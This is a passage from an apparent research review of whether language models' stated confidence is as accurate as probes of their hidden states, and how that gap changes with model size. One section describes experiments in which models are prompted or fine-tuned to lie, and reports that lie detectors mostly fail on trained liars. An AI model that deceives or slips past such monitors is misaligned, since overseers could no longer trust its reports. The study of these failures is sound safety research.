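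Shen also tried recalibrating the models by rescaling their confidence scores. Temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used on their reinforcement-learned model, divides the log-odds by a positive constant, so it cannot move confidence from above 50% to below it. Gemma 3 1B was always more than 50% confident but got only 25.5% of the ARC questions right, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.245, and in practice it reached 0.262. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which lets confidence fall below 50%, and it reduced the ECE to 0.030.

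Shen fitted these corrections to 200 labelled questions per set. After Platt scaling, ECE was between 0.015 and 0.116 for all eleven models on both sets, with no clear relation to size. A user who can label a few hundred answers can therefore remove most of the larger models' advantage in calibration, though AUROC does not change.

Shen then looked for confidence thresholds above which a model would, with 95% certainty, be wrong at most 20% of the time. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had one. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B had thresholds on ARC-Challenge mainly because they were accurate overall, and those thresholds accepted over 93% of answers. The 14B model's threshold on TruthfulQA relied on its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It accepted 44% of answers, of which 14% were wrong, compared with 21.5% of all answers.

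### Evidence of improvement in larger models

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found that larger and more accurate models generally state more reliable confidence. They tested twelve models on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and AIME. Their Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS, measures how useful a stated confidence s would be to people with different tolerances for error. Each person accepts the answer only if s is at least their threshold t. A right answer earns them 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and ignoring the answer earns nothing. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is

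- s for a right answer
- s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong answer.

A wrong answer therefore scores −1.40 when given with 90% confidence and −3.62 when given with 99% confidence, so a few very confident mistakes can outweigh many right answers.

They also report the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged as one accepts the model's answers from most to least confident. Lower is better. AURC falls when a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence ranks answers no better, though it is often described as a measure of ranking. If confidence carries no information, AURC equals the overall error rate e. If every right answer ranks above every wrong one, it equals e + (1 − e)·ln(1 − e). The last column below shows how far each model's AURC is from the first value toward the second, calculated from the published results for Mistral's Small,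 Medium and Large models.

| Test | Accuracy (S / M / L) | ECE (S / M / L) | Share of possible ranking gain (S / M / L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 11% / 20% / 29% | 0.83 / 0.69 / 0.64 | 0% / 18% / 9% |
| MedQA | 80% / 85% / 75% | 0.11 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 50% / 51% / 83% |
| AIME | 5% / 30% / 43% | 0.63 / 0.55 / 0.44 | 47% / 55% / 85% |

On SimpleQA, the improvement in ECE resembles the one in Shen's small models. A model's average stated confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 0.94, 0.89 and 0.93 for the three sizes, so the models probably stayed about equally confident while their accuracy rose. Their confidence was also nearly useless for ranking these answers. On MedQA, the Large model ranked its answers much better than the other two did, although its ECE was no lower than the Small model's. The AIME results suggest the same pattern, but they come from only 60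 problems.

The overall trend had clear exceptions. On AIME, GPT-4o was right more often than Mistral Small (12% versus 5%) but had a far worse BAS (−5.06 versus −1.68) because it was much more confident in its mistakes.

The prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, the BAS of the 70B Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy and AURC hardly changed, so the new prompt mostly lowered the model's stated confidence without improving how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones.

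*BAS* compares models that differ in many ways besides size. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, used only the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. They fine-tuned each model for two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. They found no consistent relationship between size and calibration, but they measured calibration using the probabilities the models gave to their chosen labels rather than confidence stated in words. ECE rose with size on the first task, from 0.013 to 0.055 to 0.110, but the 70B model had the lowest ECE on the second.

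Written confidence followed a different pattern.

| Llama 2 model | Sentence inference: accuracy / mean written confidence | Matching questions: accuracy / mean written confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 85.5% / 99.0% | 89.0% / 99.0% |
| 13B | 88.3% / 98.7% | 89.1% / 98.8% |
| 70B | 91.1% / 89.8% | 92.3% / 93.8% |

The two smaller models stated confidence above 90% almost every time. The 70B model's average confidence was within two points of its accuracy, both because it was more accurate and because it was less confident. On sentence inference, its confidence also varied more, with 19% of its answers given a confidence between 60% and 80%. Rai and colleagues do not report whether the model was less confident when it was wrong, so the results show better average calibration but not whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Because the study tested only three sizes, it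 also cannot show where between 13B and 70B the change happens.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence scores stay the same when the prompt or answer is rephrased and change when the answer's meaning changes, as they should. Across eleven models, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters, they found a mild but often inconsistent improvement with size. The result pools nine ways of estimating confidence, so it may not hold for confidence stated in words.

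Written confidence behaved almost like a constant score, which would pass the rephrasing tests perfectly. On science questions, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for robustness to rephrased prompts and 1.00 for stability across equivalent answers, but only 0.03 for sensitivity to answers with different meanings. Its average AUROC was 0.64 on these questions and 0.66 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Xia and colleagues barely changed the meaning of the request for a short answer, so their tests give little evidence about larger changes to the prompt, such as a different format for the confidence.

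### The scale offered to the model

Models asked to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 use very little of that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% overall, so a score of 100 gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

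They then changed the scale and measured discrimination with meta-d′, a statistic from psychology. It takes the share H of right answers whose confidence is above a cut-off and the share F of wrong answers above the same cut-off:

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are above the cut-off, meta-d′ is 1.37. A value of 0 means that confidence does not separate them at all.

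Two pairs of models from the same family allow a comparison by size. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model, total / active parameters | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400B / 17B | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 109B / 17B | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3 235B, 235B / 22B | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
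| Qwen3 30B, 30B / 3B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

The larger model in each family did better on every scale. On the usual 0–100 scale, it also had a higher AUROC (0.84 versus 0.80 for Llama 4, and 0.82 versus 0.74 for Qwen3) and a lower ECE. But the choice of scale can matter more than model size. The 235B Qwen model separated right from wrong answers less well on a 60–100 scale than the 30B model did on a 0–100 scale. This makes it hard to combine studies that use different scales into one trend.

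The 0–20 scale gave the highest meta-d′ for all six models and for a seventh, the 8B Llama 3. Dai and Wang suggest that five or six levels are too coarse and that a hundred lead models to fall back on familiar round numbers. Models still did this on unusual scales. When asked for a number from 3 to 38, Qwen3 30B gave answers well outside the range 21% of the time.

The drop on the 60–100 scale may be partly an artefact. Dai and Wang converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 but kept the cut-offs at 0.9 and 0.95. An answer of 95 becomes 0.95 on the original scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that kept writing 95 would fall below both cut-offs. AUROC would avoid this problem.

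Their AUROC values should also be read with some caution. If all of Gemini's answers came from a single pool, the figures above would limit its AUROC to about 0.57, but the reported value is 0.79. Averaging over three datasets may explain some of the difference. The comparisons between scales are probably more trustworthy than the absolute values, which are much higher than those Shen found in small models.

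### Longer reasoning in a model of fixed size

Stated confidence can improve a great deal without a change in model size. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave DeepSeek's 32B Qwen reasoning model 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned before answering. If it began to end its reasoning early, they added "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the limit, they cut the reasoning off and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%.

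| Questions | No reasoning: accuracy / AUROC | About 200 tokens: accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 39% / 0.56 | 55% / 0.72 |
| Factual recall (126) | 51% / 0.66 | 53% / 0.84 |
| Mathematics (134) | 27% / 0.59 | 56% / 0.73 |

When the model reasoned for even longer, AUROC over all questions rose as high as 0.88. Its confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers but fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

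The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, so the rise in AUROC cannot come from a large change in which mistakes it made. Podolak and Verma think the model detects its uncertainty by writing down alternative answers. A separate model given only the reasoning could predict similar confidence levels, which supports this explanation. Semantic entropy, calculated from ten short answers without reasoning, also reached an AUROC of 0.88 while using about as many tokens as the 200-token condition.

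They also conclude that the model has no hidden information about its confidence until it explores possible answers, but the probe results contradict this. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used hidden states from the same 32B model, taken before it had written anything, to predict its success on questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.88. A better explanation is that the model already has some of the information but does not express it when it has to answer immediately.

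A fair test of size must therefore hold reasoning length constant. Otherwise, a large reasoning model may beat a small ordinary one because it writes more before stating its confidence.

### ConfidenceBench and product tiers

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely disclose their size. Accuracy and product tier (such as "Pro" or "Mini") are the available substitutes for size, but neither separates the effects of size from those of training.

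ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each type. The types were physical puzzles, precise calculations, recalling a specific word from a book, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models stated a probability from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, just ahead of a human volunteer with internet access at 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, so five of the 15 models did worse than that.

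The researchers report that the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. Part of that advantage comes from accuracy alone, so the table compares each score with a(1 − a), the Brier score a model with accuracy a would get if it stated a as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 35% |
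| GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 48% worse |

On this measure, the three GPT-5 models do equally well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer has an advantage over Flash. The larger model still does better in the Claude and Gemini 3.1 pairs. The GPT-5 comparison is imperfect because Nano gave no usable answer to 19% of questions, and the benchmark assigned those a confidence of 25%.

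GPT-5's score changed with reasoning effort, from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. The benchmark is easier than it may seem, because its mixture of questions lets a model earn a good score partly by recognising which questions are unknowable. That is a different ability from telling which of its answers to ordinary questions are wrong.

### How often leading models guess

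A model can also show its confidence by declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a large set of difficult factual questions that allow models to say they do not know. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

It is the share of questions the model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

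The rates differ widely between leading models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort guess on only 4% of such questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, but still often guesses when it does not know the answer. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it does not get right.

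Very small models can have low rates too. LFM3-1.7B is third lowest at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B was lowest at 1% on an earlier 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis ranking. The rate doesn't account for questions a model could have answered but declined, so a model that refused everything would score 0%. It measures willingness to guess, and is little evidence of discrimination without a count of unnecessary refusals.

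Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less. Among Anthropic's models, the small Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on under 30% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 48% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus.

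Guessing rates can also change faster than knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, and the two Gemini 4 models each had a rate of 4% a year later. The benchmark dropped its easiest questions in between, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Changes in post-training that make models more willing to say they don't know are a more plausible cause than growth in size.

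## Internal and stated signals measured on the same questions

Even in models from 2019 and 2021, probes judged facts slightly better than the models did when asked. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The direct query used the probability the model gave to each of two possible answers. The probe was a linear classifier on the last layer's final hidden state. Both methods judged answers supplied by the datasets, so the labels were the same for both models.

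| Dataset | GPT2-XL: query / probe | GPT-J: query / probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% / 62.9% | 61.8% / 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% / 78.8% | 84.1% / 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false assertions) | 51.1% / 63.5% | 50.4% / 71.0% |

The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons, and its lead was larger for GPT-J on SciQ and CREAK. Only the SciQ results are very informative. On BoolQ, neither method did much better than always answering "yes", which is correct for about 62% of the questions. On CREAK, querying was only about as accurate as guessing for both models, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

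When the probe and the query disagreed on BoolQ and SciQ, the probe was rarely confident and right while the query was confident and wrong. More often, at least one of them was unsure, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The probe also missed some of the information in the output, since a weighted average of the two methods raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, nearly two points above the probe alone.

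### When only the probe gets labelled examples

The comparison favours the probe, because it learns from many labelled examples while the query gets none. To see how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and queried it again. The fine-tuned model's queries beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, while the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A gap between probe and query can therefore come from the labels as much as from information missing from the output. But fine-tuning also changes the hidden states, so a fairer test would have included a new probe on the fine-tuned model.

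A much smaller correction can remove most of a gap in accuracy. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The 0.6B model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe was right 89.8% of the time on logical structures absent from its training data.

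The 0.6B model always gave YES a higher probability than NO, but the margin was usually wider when the conclusion was valid. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off to this margin and again tested it on structures not used for fitting. This raised accuracy to 81.0% and closed more than three quarters of the gap in accuracy.

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
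| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the YES-minus-NO margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference in AUROC, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, so the objection about unequal training is weaker for that measure. Four labelled examples in the prompt raised the 0.6B model's accuracy to about 82%, but its AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that examples improved the calibration of P(True) more than its discrimination.

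The choice of stated signal also changes the apparent effect of size. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when judged by written answers, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. It did not do worse when judged by the margin.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives further evidence that calibration comparisons should apply the same correction to every method. Before any correction, a linear probe had the best Brier score of the methods tested. After Platt scaling of every method's scores, the best output-based method had an ECE of 0.016 and a Brier score of 0.187, compared with 0.184 for the probe. Comparing raw ECE would have greatly exaggerated the probe's advantage.

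Villuri and colleagues supplied the conclusions in their main experiment. When the models wrote their own, the evidence for an internal advantage disappeared. At 4B, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a hidden-state probe. Many wrong answers were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could recognise without access to the model.

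### Ranking every plausible answer to a question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models encode more facts than their outputs reveal. They used about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label released a record. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

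They define knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

K resembles AUROC, except that it counts ties as failures and compares answers to the same question. A score that tracks only how easy a question is would therefore not raise K.

One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

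| Answer | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The two right and four wrong answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. P(True) fails on three of them. It gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and it scores "Volvo" below both "BMW Group" and "BMW". The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs, even though its score for "Volvo" is only 0.080.

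The probe had the highest average K on all four topics for all three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and the probe's lead over it averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the models to state their confidence as a number, but left this method out of the study because it did much worse in early tests.

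These percentages are relative to the stated signal, so a weak P(True) makes the gap look larger. K cannot exceed 1, so a 57% lead requires P(True) to have a K below about 0.64. Llama's gap is small largely because P(True) did better there than the other two output-based scores, which the probe beat by considerably more.

The unequal-training objection applies here too, because the researchers trained the probe on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions but gave P(True) no examples. Rescaling P(True) could not change K, but fine-tuning the model might.

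On an average of 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. This gain was smaller than a 40% lead might suggest, partly because the right answer was often missing from the samples.

The study cannot show a trend with size, because its models have 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters and come from different families. Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger models because generating, grading and scoring so many answers would have taken too many resources. The gap was four times as large in the 9B model as in the 8B model, which is too big a difference to attribute to one billion extra parameters. A difference between a small model from one family and a large model from another could therefore reflect the families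 more than the sizes.

### Three signals in Qwen2.5

Ghosh and colleagues compared a probe, stated confidence and agreement among samples in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests before seeing the results. The questions covered factual recall (PopQA and SimpleQA) and maths (GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH).

For each question, they sampled ten answers and calculated the semantic entropy of those answers. Their probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the entropy would be above or below the median. It did not predict whether an answer was right, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would count as consistent.

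A question's wording alone often predicted this label. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probe became informative. In 9 of the 11 usable combinations of model and factual question set, the probe at that layer did no better than a classifier that used only weighted word counts.

Later layers were more informative. At the best layer, the probe beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. These margins are somewhat inflated, because the best of 21 layers was chosen on the same questions used to compute the score. The probe's AUROC did not clearly improve with model size. On PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the best AUROC fell from 0.94 at 1.5B to 0.91 at 3B and 0.86 at 7B in the instruction-tuned models. On SimpleQA, it went from 0.82 to 0.78 to 0.85.

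Stated confidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. They wanted a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.13 between a 0–100 score and five verbal labels, 0.25 between the labels and a choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between the score and that choice. On the 0–100 scale, 87% of responses were 90 or higher. When the models could pass on the same questions, they did so 27% of the time.

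To compare the signals as predictors of correctness, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts, a method known as the Murphy decomposition:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

With predictions sorted into bins, and with ȳ as the overall share of right answers,

- reliability = Σ (n_b / N) · (conf_b − acc_b)²
- resolution = Σ (n_b / N) · (acc_b − ȳ)²
- uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ).

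Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between the bins, which means the signal separates easy cases from hard ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and answers. Here 28% of the answers were right, so uncertainty was 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. The last column below divides resolution by uncertainty.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Share of uncertainty resolved |
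|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 16% |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 31% |

Stated confidence was as well calibrated as the probe but separated right from wrong answers less well. Agreement had the worst calibration but the best Brier score, so the most useful signal came from the model's outputs rather than its hidden states. A probe trained directly on correctness might have done better.

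Some of the resolution probably reflects differences between tasks. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately for each combination of model and task, so even a constant score would have come out higher for easy combinations than for hard ones. All three signals benefit from this, so it does not readily explain why their resolutions differ. But the stated labels may be even less informative about individual questions than the 16% figure suggests. The table also pools 842 questions across models of different sizes, so it cannot show whether the gap changes with size.

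### Image questions, model size and quantisation

Assessing claims that the gap widens with size requires checking which models are being compared. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a family of models that accept images and text, on identifying food in 100 photographs. The photographs were shown clean and with 18 kinds of damage, such as blur, glare and low light. Ferdous varied both the number of parameters and the quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits.

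| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Responses with a usable confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Difference | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Ferdous calls the average probability of the answer's tokens "internal confidence". This measure comes from the model's output probabilities, not from a probe, so the study compares two kinds of output.

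The gap was 0.19 in the 4-bit 2B model and 0.29 in the 4-bit 7B model, and Ferdous concludes that it widens with size. But the 16-bit 2B model had a larger gap than either, 0.39. Quantising that model lowered the AUROC of its token probability by 0.15, so the 7B model was compared with a weakened 2B model. The study did not include a 16-bit 7B model, so it cannot show whether the gap also widens with size at full precision.

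The AUROCs are also rough. At 93.5% accuracy, the 7B model averaged only six or seven mistakes per 100 images. Stated confidence is available for only 64% of the 4-bit 2B model's responses, and these may not be typical of the rest.

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), a companion study of models with about 2 billion parameters, token probability was not always a safe alternative to stated confidence. The 16-bit Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. The AUROC of its token probability was usually above 0.9 but fell to 0.62 on the darkest images. Accuracy on those images was 22%, compared with 60% for the same model in the other study. Differences in prompting or answer grading may explain the accuracy gap and could also have affected the confidence scores.

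### Forecasts and factual answers

Probes usually rank answers better than written confidence does, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found in 33 of 36 comparisons. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the two on four sets of factual questions and two families of reasoning models. A linear probe, read where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, did better on all 24 measurements of expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC and Brier score, with an ECE 5 to 38 times lower. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that linear probes did better in each of its three subject areas.

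Forecasting is an exception. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested an 8B model already trained to predict real-world events and two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash (about 30 billion total parameters) and GLM-4.5-Air (about 106 billion). The probes combined hidden states from many tokens of the prompt and reasoning.

| Model | AUROC: probe / stated | ECE: probe / stated |
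|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 / 0.758 | 0.044 / 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 / 0.669 | 0.054 / 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 / 0.691 | 0.102 / 0.255 |

On the 8B model, the probe was better calibrated than the stated probabilities but ranked forecasts no better. The model's training for this task may have improved how well its stated probabilities ranked forecasts, but that improvement did not carry over to every new source of questions. On one set drawn from Al Jazeera news, the AUROC of the stated probabilities dropped to 0.587.

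The probe's lead in AUROC was similar on the two GLM models, at 0.10 and 0.09. Some of their reasoning already mentioned an answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up. Without those cases, the lead was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. The two models also belong to different generations, so either comparison is weak evidence about size.

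A maths experiment in the same study used a version of Qwen3-8B trained both to solve problems and to state its confidence accurately. On competition problems, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 after recalibration, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still best at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.929. The next best signal, the probability of the response's tokens, reached 0.865. Training a model to state its confidence can therefore remove the probe's advantage in calibration without removing its advantage in discrimination.

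### Detecting prompted lies

A lie detector can test whether a model's hidden states reveal that it is giving a wrong answer when it could give the right one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each model, they kept only the trivia questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which limits the advantage larger models get from knowing more facts. They then used other prompts that told the model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie.

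Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies. They correlated it with each model's score on a general capability index from Artificial Analysis. The paper gives only the range of the four correlations, so the correlations below are calculated from its results for each model.

| Detector | What it uses | Rank correlation with capability |
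|---|---|---|
| Judge | Another model reads the reasoning and answer | 0.71 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Hidden state as the model answers that question | 0.54 |
| Apollo probe | Hidden states while the model gives its original answer | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities for 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.41 |

All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The correlations measure how consistent each trend is, not how fast a detector improves. The judge's high correlation is partly due to its doing little better than chance on three of the weakest models, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning first.

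Capability is also different from size. Llama 3.3 70B scores 14 on the index, while the much newer Qwen3.5 4B scores 27. Four Qwen3 models give a cleaner comparison:

| Qwen3 model | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

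Both probes did best at 14B, while the detectors that use only the model's output improved slowly or levelled off. From the smallest Gemma 4 model to the 31B one, the Apollo probe rose from 0.79 to 0.95 and the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The effect of size thus depends on the probe, and perhaps also on the detectors' cut-offs, which affect balanced accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie instead of prompting them to, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for every detector except the judge.

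*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) also measured a stated signal, separate from these detectors, by asking models whether they had lied. Small models were close to chance, Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the prompt and type of lie, and Qwen3 235B reached 0.98 to 0.99. This is a large improvement, although the researchers found it difficult to label lies reliably.

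Some of that improvement probably comes from the models being better at reading transcripts. Models of every size did better when the prompt asked whether "the AI" in a conversation had lied than when it asked "Did you lie?". Determining whether the gap narrowed would require a probe comparison on the same transcripts.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on labelled examples to detect lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. To compare a probe fairly with a stated signal, researchers should therefore train both equally and test both on kinds of question that neither saw in training.

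### How the gap changes with size

The table below lists the comparisons that include more than one model size. The gap is the internal score minus the stated score. The last column divides the stated signal's error by the internal signal's error, so 2 means the stated signal has twice the error. This ratio helps show whether a gap shrinks only because both signals are close to perfect. The values for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are averages over their six question sets.

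| Study | Models, smaller to larger | Stated signal | Gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, 4B, 8B | YES-minus-NO margin | 0.076, 0.010, 0.008 | 3.1, 1.9, 1.8 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Llama 8B, 70B | Written confidence | 0.19, 0.08 | 1.7, 1.3 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Qwen 7B, 32B | Written confidence | 0.14, 0.19 | 1.5, 1.7 |
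| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | GLM-4.7-Flash, GLM-4.5-Air | Written confidence | 0.10, 0.09 | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL 2B, 7B (both 4-bit) | Written confidence | 0.19, 0.29 | 2, about 15 |
| Liu and colleagues, SciQ | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | Answer probability | 2.7, 4.5 points | 1.1, 1.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, CREAK | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | Answer probability | 12.4, 20.6 points | 1.3, 1.7 |
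| Liu and colleagues, BoolQ | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | Answer probability | 1.1, 0.7 points | 1.0, 1.0 |

The gap does not change consistently with model size. It narrows in Qwen3 and Llama, widens in the other two Qwen comparisons and hardly changes in GLM. The results for GPT2-XL and GPT-J depend on the dataset. The ratio of errors gives similar results, so the disagreement does not come from the choice of measurement scale.

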